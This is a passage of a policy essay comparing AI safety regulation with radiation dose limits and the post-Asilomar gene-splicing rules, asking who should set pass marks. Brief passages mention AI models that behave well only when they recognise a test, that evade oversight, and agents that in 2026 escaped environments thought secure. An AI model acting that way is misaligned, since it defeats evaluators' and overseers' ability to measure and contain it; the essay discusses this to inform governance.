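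The AI Office would need skilled people to argue such a case. Some months before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe, reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. If the chairs' estimate of 5 to 15 developers is still correct, that is about three to eight people per developer. The chairs had asked for a safety unit of 100. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. When developers write their own criteria, the regulator needs more expertise because it has to assess a different argument from each company.

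### What American state laws measure against

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also leaves the thresholds to developers. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". They must follow the framework and may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

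The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no minimum probability for that harm. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a chance of one in 10,000 a year is material.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't name the International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus. A set of test methods written by an international panel could qualify as an international standard if a recognised body adopted it, while a survey of research probably couldn't. The law also refers to consensus within the industry rather than among scientists. Its opening findings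 endorse the policy principles of an expert working group that California's governor convened, but such findings impose no duties, and the principles contain no pass mark.

New York came closer to setting a pass mark. Its RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts are used to deciding what is unreasonable, though usually after an accident and with earlier cases to guide them. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's, leaving developers to set their own pass mark in New York too. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

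Illinois went further on checking with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Financial auditors check companies against accounting standards, which determine what counts as revenue regardless of what the company would prefer. AI auditors have no equivalent for acceptable risk, so unless somebody writes one before 2028, they will probably mostly check whether a company followed its own framework. That would be useful, because outsiders now have little way of knowing. But an auditor could give a clean report to both companies in the earlier example, the one that acts at 2 points of uplift and the one that acts at 12.

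### The bills in Congress

The three federal proposals of late 2026 would increase the demand for criteria. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe them, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act includes an approval system, so officials would need grounds for approving as well as refusing. The SAFE AI Act, which is the only one still in draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, giving a new regulator time to write some criteria. The EU's experts had nine months and produced detailed rules for testing a model, but no common limit on how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

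## Radiation protection: separate bodies for evidence, dose limits and standards

Unlike the drafters of the EU's code, radiation experts have been willing to recommend common numerical limits. They have done so since 1934, and most governments have put some version of these limits into law. They divide the work between a UN committee that reviews the evidence, an independent commission that recommends limits and a UN agency that writes safety standards.

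### The chain from evidence to law

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) assesses the evidence. According to the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (1992), the Assembly created it by a resolution of 3 December 1955, when several countries were testing nuclear weapons in the open air. The committee estimates how much radiation people receive and how much harm it does, and leaves dose limits to other bodies.

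The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends dose limits. It is a registered charity that grew out of a congress of radiologists in 1928, and no government has to follow its advice. The ICRP spent eight years on its current general recommendations, which date from 2007. It consulted the public twice, and a main commission of 13 people approved the final text.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then draws on both bodies to write safety standards. These standards bind the agency itself and the projects it assists. Other users can choose whether to adopt them, and most do. In 2007 the ICRP wrote that its advice underlay "virtually all" international standards and national regulations in the field.

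The limits are in sieverts, which measure the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of the body, adjusted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs exposed. The average person receives about 2.4 thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv), a year from natural sources.

This is how the limit for workers passes along the chain:

| Body | Contribution | Yearly limit for workers |
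|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Estimates of risk | None |
| ICRP | Recommendation | 20 mSv averaged over five years, and never more than 50 mSv in one year |
| IAEA | International standard | The same |
| European Union | Binding directive | 20 mSv in any one year, with exceptions up to 50 mSv |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Binding regulation | 50 mSv in any one year |

The usual limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year at every stage after UNSCEAR's review of the evidence. None of these limits applies to patients, whose doctors weigh the dose against the medical benefit.

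The American figure is the limit the ICRP recommended in 1977. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) gives it in an older unit, as 5 rem. The ICRP lowered its recommendation in 1990, but the United States never lowered its limit to match. Regulators generally copy the ICRP's number into their own rules, so a new recommendation does not change a country's limit until its regulator adopts it.

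### The risk from a year at the limit

In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP puts the risk to adult workers at 4.2% per sievert. For a worker who receives the full 20 mSv (0.02 Sv) in a year,

added lifetime risk = yearly dose × risk per sievert = 0.02 × 4.2% = 0.084%,

or about 1 in 1,200. The risk per sievert is higher for the whole population, at 5.7%, because it includes children. A year at the public limit therefore adds 0.001 × 5.7%, or about 1 in 17,500.

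"Risk" here means what the ICRP calls detriment. It consists almost entirely of cancer, with each type weighted by how often it kills and how much it damages survivors' lives. The rest is a small allowance for inherited disease.

The risk grows with each year of exposure. Someone who received 20 mSv every year from the age of 18 to 65 would accumulate 0.94 Sv, a dose few workers come close to, and the same arithmetic gives an added risk of about 4%.

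The 4.2% comes mainly from a study of survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings in Japan. Researchers have followed them for decades and compared their cancers with their estimated doses. But the survivors received their doses almost instantly, while a worker's dose builds up over years, and experiments on animals and cells suggest that slow exposure does less harm. The ICRP therefore divides the cancer risk by two, which it calls a "broad whole number judgement". A committee of the US National Academies preferred to divide by 1.5, which would raise the risk from a year at the limit to about 0.11%.

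### How the ICRP decided what was tolerable

For some kinds of harm, scientists can come close to setting a limit by themselves. Radiation burns occur only above a certain dose, so a limit below that dose prevents them. Cataracts also seemed to occur only above a certain dose, and the ICRP had a separate limit of 150 mSv a year for the lens of the eye. It cut that limit to 20 mSv a year in 2011, after new evidence showed that cataracts formed at much lower doses than researchers had thought.

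Cancer is different because nobody has found a dose below which the risk disappears. The ICRP accepts that it can't draw a clear line between "safe" and "dangerous" doses, and that the level of protection has to depend on "what is deemed acceptable".

In 1977 the ICRP answered that question by comparing radiation work with other jobs. In industries with a good safety record, accidents killed no more than about 1 worker in 10,000 each year. The ICRP expected average doses to be about a tenth of any limit, so with a limit of 50 mSv the average worker would receive about 5 mSv. At the 1977 estimate of 1.4% per sievert, that meant a risk of 0.7 in 10,000, which was within the range for a safe industry.

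By 1990, cancers among the atomic bomb survivors had shown that radiation was more dangerous than the 1977 estimate, which was a fatal cancer risk of about 1% per sievert. ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) put the risk at 4% per sievert for workers. The ICRP compared the deaths and lost years of life that yearly doses of 10, 20, 30 and 50 mSv over a working life would cause, and chose 20 mSv as just tolerable.

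Science prompted the change but didn't determine the new limit. In 1977, the estimated risk of a fatal cancer from a year at the old limit was 0.05 Sv × 1% per Sv, or 0.05%. At the new limit it was 0.02 Sv × 4% per Sv, or 0.08%. The ICRP had cut the permitted dose by 60% but accepted a higher estimated risk. Keeping the old level of risk would have meant a limit of 12.5 mSv.

The gap between the dose limits for workers and the public is also a judgment. Workers know about the risk, get paid and have their doses monitored, while the public includes children and people who never agreed to any exposure. The ICRP noted in 1990 that natural sources other than radon give people about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that in some places. An extra 1 mSv is therefore within the range that people already live with, although this doesn't prove it is harmless.

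The ICRP's 1990 text openly states that the framework for radiation protection must include "social as well as scientific judgements", and its 2007 text adds that other societies might judge differently. A 2025 poster by an ICRP task group, *Reasonableness and Tolerability in the System of Radiological Protection*, states that no universal level of risk separates the tolerable from the intolerable.

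The ICRP was less obviously the right body to make these judgments. In 2007 most of its members were biologists and doctors, who know a great deal about radiation but have no special authority on how much cancer a society should accept. In the ICRP's defence, governments can reject its advice, as the United States has done. But a small country's regulator will find it hard to challenge a number backed by experts worldwide, so in many places the ICRP's view of what is tolerable has probably become law without much debate.

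### The linear no-threshold assumption

Multiplying a dose by a fixed risk per sievert assumes that risk is proportional to dose down to zero. This assumption is called the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. Under it, if 100 mSv adds a risk of 0.5%, then 10 mSv adds 0.05% and 1 mSv adds 0.005%.

Scientists have argued about this for decades. Some think cells repair the damage from small doses so well that there is a practical threshold, as the French academies of science and medicine argued in 2005. A few go further and believe small doses are good for people, an idea known as hormesis. But the US National Academies committee supported the linear model in 2006, and UNSCEAR had taken a similar view in 2000.

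The dispute has lasted because the effect, if it exists, is tiny compared with the number of cancers that people get anyway. Suppose that 25% of people die of cancer without extra radiation, and that radiation adds 5% per sievert. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an exposed group and an equally large unexposed one, at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need about

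n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ (added risk)²

people in each group. For a dose of 1 Sv, the added risk is 5% and n is about 1,200. For 100 mSv it is about 118,000, and for 10 mSv nearly 12 million. Each tenfold reduction in dose requires a hundred times as many people, and at the lowest doses a slight difference in smoking between the groups could easily swamp the result.

Nuclear News describes two ongoing studies of radiation workers, one covering about a million people. Their results so far support a linear relationship between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. But the ICRP thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever verify the linear model unambiguously.

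The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) could set limits anyway because it adopted the linear no-threshold (LNT) model as a working convention. In 1966 it acknowledged that the assumption might be wrong, but was satisfied that it was unlikely to underestimate the risk. In 2007 it called the model "a prudent basis" for protection.

The convention also makes the system much easier to run. A worker who receives 5 mSv from one employer and 3 mSv from another has a total dose of 8 mSv, and each employer's share of the risk is proportional to its share of the dose. If there were a threshold at 7 mSv, neither dose alone would cause harm, and it would be hard to say which employer had caused the harm.

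The worker limit depends only partly on LNT. A whole career at 20 mSv a year adds up to almost 1 Sv, and there is direct evidence at that level from the bomb survivors, although they were exposed much faster. The model matters most for small doses, where it implies that cutting a worker's exposure from 2 mSv to 1 mSv still does some good.

The ICRP also warns against using the convention to predict deaths from very small doses to large populations, because the uncertainty at those doses is too great. For example, if a billion people each received a thousandth of a millisievert, multiplying their total dose by 5% per sievert would predict 50 deaths.

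### The American challenge of 2025 and 2026

Under the ICRP's system, employers must keep doses below the limit and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. This follows from LNT because, if every dose carries some risk, a dose is worth avoiding when that can be done cheaply.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to think again about using LNT and ALARA. In the order's words, quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), ALARA "is predicated on LNT". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order called the models flawed and asked the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. The administration wants to build many more reactors, partly to supply data centres, and sees the radiation rules as an obstacle.

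In 2015 the NRC received petitions to stop using LNT as the main basis for its standards, and it later rejected them. The agency is now less independent of the White House. In a letter to state radiation officials, the NRC (2026) explained that its rulemaking had become subject to the executive order on regulatory review that covers other agencies, which changed how and when it could consult outsiders.

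Even so, the proposed rule that the NRC published in July 2026 keeps LNT. The NRC discussed the model's limits but found that "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative model exists at this time". The rule would keep the main dose limits but replace ALARA with specific steps that employers must take at specific doses. In one example, they would have to provide training at 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring at 5 mSv. A worker could also receive up to 100 mSv in one year, twice the normal limit, if the five-year average stayed below 50 mSv.

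The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). His argument has some merit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shield costs $100,000 a year and saves ten workers 1 mSv each. It prevents 0.00042 of a serious cancer a year (0.01 × 4.2%), at a cost of about $240 million per cancer. Most people would call that unreasonable, but the NRC argues that in practice inspectors and employers have pursued reductions "without a reasonable stopping point".

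Critics think the proposal would make substantial changes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the NRC of bending to political pressure while confirming the science behind LNT. Nicole Martinez, a radiation scientist who serves on the ICRP, told Nuclear News that she liked the idea of graded requirements but thought 5 mSv was too high a threshold for giving workers individual dosimeters. She also objected to extending the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose.

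The proposal would also raise the limit on the public's exposure from radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The NRC estimates that over 70 years this would increase fatal cancers from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people. The linear model gives the same answer:

0.00025 Sv × 70 × 5% per sievert ≈ 0.09%.

So the NRC's own estimate of how many deaths the change would cause agrees with the model that the president had asked it to reconsider. The savings the NRC estimates look modest by comparison, at about $10.5 million a year for the industry, the states and the NRC combined.

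The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA. The NRC took comments on its proposal until 31 August, and *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the change as pending a few days before the deadline. The physics organisation AIP reported that officials expected to issue the final rules in November, but it isn't clear whether they did.

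### What AI regulators could borrow

Separating assessment from recommendation lets people dispute a limit without rejecting the evidence. European and American regulators can use the same estimate of cancer risk and set limits that differ by a factor of 2.5. Similarly, one panel could estimate how much an AI model helps people make biological weapons, and another body could recommend how much help is acceptable. A government that disliked the recommendation would then have less reason to attack the estimate.

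The American dispute tests this arrangement. The president could tell the NRC to reconsider LNT but had no authority over UNSCEAR or the ICRP. The NRC kept LNT because there was no rival model that other experts accepted. It conceded on ALARA, which depends much more on how a society weighs money against health. An elected government is entitled to change that balance, and because the NRC kept the risk estimate, the public can see roughly how much harm to health the change would cause.

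In practice the bodies aren't completely separate. The ICRP has its own committee on radiation effects and did its own review of LNT, and its chairman in 2007 worked for Sweden's radiation regulator. Stating clearly which conclusions are scientific and which are judgments seems to matter more than having entirely different people in each body.

The explicit convention is also worth borrowing. When the evidence is insufficient, experts can agree on an assumption, label it as one and explain why they chose it. For AI models that recognise tests, a regulator's convention could be to count only the tasks in which the model showed no sign of doing so, and to assume that the failure rate in those tasks applied everywhere. For the model in the earlier example, which never misbehaved when it recognised a test, the official failure rate would then be 5% instead of 0.5%.

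But the ICRP had good reason to think that its convention, if wrong, would overstate the danger. The AI convention could overstate or understate the danger, because a model may recognise a test without showing that it has. A regulator could still use the AI convention, but would need a wider safety margin.

### No sievert for alignment

All of this depends on measuring dose. In 1928, the year the ICRP began, radiologists agreed on an international unit for X-rays, and the first numerical limit followed six years later. Today, laboratories maintain physical standards for the energy that radiation deposits, so two competent inspectors should get similar readings from the same source.

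The sievert is partly a convention. Nobody can directly measure a person's effective dose, so inspectors estimate it from measurements such as the reading on a worker's badge, then apply agreed weights. Energy from alpha particles, for instance, counts 20 times as much as the same amount from X-rays. For regulatory purposes, the ICRP fixes the models and weights "by convention" and treats them as exact, although it knows they aren't.

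AI researchers could also agree on weights, but they have no equivalent of absorbed energy to apply them to. Because testers choose the tasks and define failure, two careful teams could report very different failure rates for the same model. Radiation doses from different sources also add up to a total that predicts harm, but no one knows how to combine a model's tendency to flatter its users with its tendency to evade oversight, or what the total would predict.

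Radiation also behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, whereas a model that recognises tests may not. And the ICRP could link its unit to deaths, because researchers had followed the bomb survivors for half a century. An AI panel copying the ICRP today could recommend limits for narrower, countable harms, such as unauthorised payments or leaked records, but not yet for misalignment, because there is no agreed quantity to limit.

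## The Asilomar meeting of 1975 and the rules for gene-splicing experiments

The people who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 wanted safety rules for gene splicing, a laboratory technique that had caused no known accident and whose dangers nobody had measured. They had almost nothing comparable to the decades of cancer records behind current radiation dose limits.

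In 1975, gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, was about three years old. A researcher cuts up DNA from two species, joins the pieces and puts the result into a host cell, usually the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the foreign gene each time it divides. This gives biologists many copies of a single gene to study, and it later let companies make human insulin. But some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and some researchers wanted to insert genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. If such bacteria infected a laboratory worker, they might conceivably spread cancer.

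### From a pause to graded safeguards

In July 1974, a committee of researchers in the field, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter raising the alarm about certain experiments and asking scientists everywhere to put them off. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history of the field, describes two types of experiment, giving bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), cites Berg's later statement that academic and industrial laboratories universally observed the pause, although no law required them to.

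The Asilomar meeting had to decide whether to end the voluntary moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1975) concluded that most of the work could go ahead, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk on a four-level scale. Because the participants knew little about the risks, they expected their estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first" and wanted the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including cloning toxin genes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

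The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these proposals into detailed rules. Its advisory committee compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item. The guidelines came out in June 1976, and NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reprints them. The drafters wrote that, without data, the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". Their rules were generally stricter than the Asilomar proposals. For example, the Asilomar text allowed one experiment with part of a monkey virus with minimal precautions, but the guidelines required one of the two most secure types of laboratory for it.

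### Secure laboratories and weakened bacteria

The guidelines define four levels of physical containment. P1 is an ordinary laboratory with good hygiene. P2 adds restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that produces a lot of airborne droplets. In a P3 laboratory, air flows inwards and nobody handles open vessels outside a cabinet. P4 is a sealed facility with air locks and showers, where researchers work through gloves attached to airtight cabinets.

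Biological containment, a newer idea, meant using bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside the laboratory. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 is the common laboratory strain K-12, which doesn't usually settle in the gut. EK2 is a version that researchers have weakened further, for instance by making it depend on unusual nutrients. EK3 is an EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

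To qualify as EK2, a system had to pass a numerical test. Outside special laboratory conditions, a genetic marker carried by the plasmid or virus could survive at a rate of no more than 1 in 100 million. NIH's *Appendix I*, from a much later version of the guidelines, still uses this figure. By the rule of three, demonstrating it takes about

3 ÷ (1/100,000,000) = 300 million

cells without a survivor. That sounds like a lot, but a dense culture contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a few drops would be enough. An AI tester who wanted an equally strict bound would need 300 million separate tasks.

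A system could pass this test and still leave survivors after a spill:

survivors = cells released × survival rate.

If one in 100 million cells survived, a one-millilitre spill containing 1 billion cells could leave 10 survivors, and a 10-litre spill could leave 100,000, so the limit on volume and the physical barriers still mattered. NIH estimated that safety cabinets could reduce exposure by a factor of 10,000, though careless work could undo much of that reduction.

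A great advantage of the survival test is that researchers can use it without knowing what the inserted gene does, because it measures whether an organism can live outside the laboratory.

### Matching an experiment to a level

The guidelines assign each type of experiment a physical and a biological level. These were some of the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher chops up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the fragments into *E. coli*:

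| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

A researcher using a shotgun experiment to look for a chicken gene would need P3 and EK2 containment. If the researcher first purified the fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes, either level could drop by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. A researcher who started with a shotgun experiment could later isolate the gene, study it thoroughly and apply to the NIH to continue at P2 with EK1.

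The Asilomar participants had expected weakened organisms to be available soon, but by January 1977 the NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems and no EK3 system. Researchers working with primate DNA therefore could not yet use the table's EK3 option and needed access to one of the few P4 laboratories.

These rules contain every part of a criterion, including the consequence, loss of NIH funding. Their weak point is the link between the categories and actual harm. The drafters assumed that DNA from species closely related to humans was more dangerous, partly because it might contain viruses that infect people. That was a sensible guess, but NIH acknowledged that others could have drawn different conclusions from the same limited data.

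### How a funder enforced the rules

The NIH could apply the guidelines without a new law because it paid for the research. Researchers had to estimate the hazard of their own experiments and choose the safeguards. A biohazard committee at their university then certified the facilities and training, and the scientists who reviewed the grant application independently assessed the hazard.

A researcher has a financial reason to comply if

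chance of detection × value of the grant > cost of the safeguards.

Suppose a grant is worth $500,000 and the safeguards cost $50,000 (both figures are invented). Complying makes financial sense if the chance of detection is above 10%. It probably is when colleagues sit on the committee and the work ends up in a journal. Other federal agencies also agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

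The NIH could not use grants to enforce its guidelines on companies that took no federal money. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a US government document, confirms that the guidelines had "no legal effect" on private research. Two environmental groups, NRDC and EDF, petitioned for regulations that would cover everyone, including companies. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. The guidelines also did not bind foreign laboratories unless they took NIH money. Britain wrote its own rules, which were broadly similar but prohibited no experiments outright.

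Some cities went further than Congress. In 1976, the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents considered whether it should proceed. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council passed the recommendations into law.

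Companies could submit to NIH review voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983. Several asked for permission to exceed the 10-litre limit to make products such as insulin. Companies may have wanted the NIH's approval to reassure neighbours and investors, but a less careful firm did not have to ask for it.

### Relaxing the rules as evidence came in

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The NIH revised the guidelines in December 1978, lowering most of the required containment levels and exempting the experiments that seemed least hazardous. It then changed the guidelines about every three months. Anyone could propose a change. The NIH published each proposal for comment, and its committee then discussed it in public and voted.

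The NIH also paid for experiments on the risks. In the best-known experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that after more than ten years and millions of clones nobody had demonstrated a hazard, and that scientists had initially overestimated the danger. The clean record alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bacteria might have been harmless or the containment might have worked. Deliberately exposing mice was more informative because containment could not explain the results.

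The order in which the NIH set its rules is as useful to a regulator as the containment levels themselves. The agency started with strict rules and made researchers argue in public for looser ones. AI companies that revised their safety frameworks after their models crossed earlier thresholds did not have to argue for the changes in public.

### Who was missing from the discussion

Many critics objected more to who had chosen the safeguards than to the safeguards themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and were making public policy in private. Berg later gave critics some support. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes his recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

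Another criticism is that the scientists at Asilomar reduced a large question to one about laboratory accidents. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in 2015 that this framing excluded ethics and weapons from consideration. Many people already cared about the ethics. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, the public often associated recombinant DNA with older ideas about redesigning human beings. The NIH left the question of altering human heredity to future "broad discussion".

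It relied on a letter from the government's arms control agency, which advised that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited using recombinant DNA to make weapons. But the treaty had no system of inspections. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Containment rules for university laboratories could not have prevented that programme.

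The organisers' defence is that they could answer a narrow question quickly and gave up some of their own experiments to do it. They also invited 16 journalists. The process became more open after the meeting, as the NIH published its records and added members from outside science to its committee.

I find the Cambridge board the most telling evidence on both sides.

Its members had no stake in the research and still arrived at rules close to the NIH's, which suggests that the scientists hadn't simply served themselves. It also suggests that the scientists had less to fear from a public debate than Berg thought.

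### Reassessments at fifty

Historians returned to the subject around the meeting's fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules like those in Cambridge enabled the biotechnology industry around Boston instead of hindering it. The area now has the world's densest cluster of such companies. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that, contrary to the usual American account, the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

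*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month later. Individual scientists organised Asilomar, while governments organised the convention. Scientists can restrain their own experiments, but a promise not to build weapons has to come from states.

### What made agreement possible, and what carries over to AI

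People worried about AI have looked to Asilomar for some time. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, an institute that works on AI risk, introduced a study that Katja Grace did for the institute. She examined whether the story of Asilomar's success was true and what it might teach. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a meeting at the same conference centre to draw up principles for AI, and in 2023 it called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the Future of Life Institute's process, which included an invitation-only conference, took over "problematic aspects of the Asilomar model".

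The AI pause proposed in 2023 also lacked the agreement of the leading AI companies, which carried on with their work. The 1974 pause had worked partly because people who would have to stop their experiments signed the letter.

The Asilomar rules were easier to apply because few laboratories could splice genes in 1975. Roughly the same is true of frontier AI today, but that may change. Vermeer classes genetic engineering as a field with low barriers to entry, and within a decade thousands of laboratories were using recombinant DNA. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, which violated his country's rules. Dangerous capabilities could spread faster than recombinant DNA techniques did, through open-weight AI models that trail the best closed ones by months.

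AI has no single main funder. Private investors and customers pay for frontier models, so a government would have to threaten to withhold something other than grants that companies value, such as access to its market or to advanced chips. Chips are probably the closest substitute for a grant, because a developer needs them before training begins. Vermeer also finds that governments control physical assets much more easily than knowledge or software.

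Containment is the part of the Asilomar approach that applies least well to AI. A sealed laboratory and a weakened host offer protection whatever the inserted gene does, much as a cap on an AI agent's payments limits the damage whatever the agent's goals. But AI agents, unlike bacteria, can plan a way out, and in 2026 some escaped from environments that their developers had thought secure. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model resembles weakening a host, except that a little further training can restore the knowledge.

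A drug company could keep its bacteria in a tank and sell the insulin, whereas an AI company sells access to the model itself and often connects it to customers' email, files and software. Graded containment therefore suits training and internal testing better than release. A regulator could require developers to isolate each new model at a level matched to its estimated capabilities, and to present evidence before moving it to a lower level.

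Vermeer suggests that governance like that of genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but potentially very dangerous. The comparison fits the danger better than the means of enforcement, because funders and chip suppliers have the least influence over accessible AI. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws a more modest lesson, that oversight and innovation can be compatible. The example of the biotechnology industry supports that view, but its early rules delayed most competing laboratories at the same time. An AI developer that accepted strict containment while its rivals did not could lose its customers before there was enough evidence to justify relaxing it.

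## What the cases share, and the arguments over asking AI bodies for criteria

In the three cases from outside AI, experts produced something that officials could apply, but in the five AI cases they mostly didn't. The EU's code came closest, though it lets companies choose the most important number.

| Case | Property | Test method | Pass mark | Who gave it force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A country's greenhouse gas emissions | Three tiers of calculation | None; each country sets its own target | Parties to the Paris Agreement |
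| International AI Safety Report | Definitions, such as "oversight evasion" | Many described, none required | None | Nobody |
| Singapore research priorities | Topics for research | Limits of current tests | None | Nobody |
| Ten principles for AI agents | Unneeded access, missing records and other weaknesses | Fairly easy to derive for some principles | Implied for least privilege | Nobody so far |
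| UN scientific panel | A definition of loss of control | None required | None | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Four compulsory risks; theft of the model | State-of-the-art evaluations; simulated attacks | Developer's choice for the risks; a described attacker for theft | Companies that sign, under the AI Act |
| Radiation protection | Dose to the body | Measurements combined with agreed weights | 20 mSv a year for workers (five-year average), 1 mSv for the public | National regulators |
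| Gene-splicing rules after Asilomar | Hazard of the experiment; survival of the host | Classification by source of DNA; survival test | A containment level; survival of at most 1 in 100 million | The NIH, through its grants |

The cases that produced criteria had both an authority willing to impose a rule and something that two inspectors would measure in roughly the same way. Knowledge of the harm mattered less. The NIH knew almost nothing about the dangers of gene splicing, but researchers could count surviving bacteria. Among the AI cases, only the EU code had an authority ready to enforce its text, and its drafters had no agreed measure of dangerous capabilities. The other four had neither such an authority nor an agreed measure of alignment.

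### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

Several people have proposed an expert body for AI modeled on the IPCC. The technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for one in October 2023. A few months earlier, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had described a "Commission on Frontier AI" in more detail in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They argued that some dangers might require international action before anyone had been harmed, and that governments couldn't prepare without a widely accepted account of where AI was heading.

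They also acknowledged that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, whereas a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. They suggested that the commission could hold workshops and publish research agendas to attract more scientists, much as the Singapore meetings later did. They doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build a scientific consensus effectively, and thought that less formal panels might respond faster.

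This proposal supports expert-written criteria less than it first appears to. Ho and colleagues suggested that the commission adopt the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy and that a different organisation set standards.

Bommasani wants scientists to go further and form a consensus on evidence, which he distinguishes from producing or summarising it. His paper, written before the UN set up its panel, argues that nobody was doing this for AI policy. He wants the NeurIPS conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to try to reach agreement on which evaluations are valid, what they cost to run and which measures would make good thresholds. For example, if a law required extra safeguards for any AI agent that scored highly on a test of hacking ability, the conference could advise on whether the test measured that ability well enough for that purpose. Bommasani accepts that the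 size of the burden on companies is not a scientific question.

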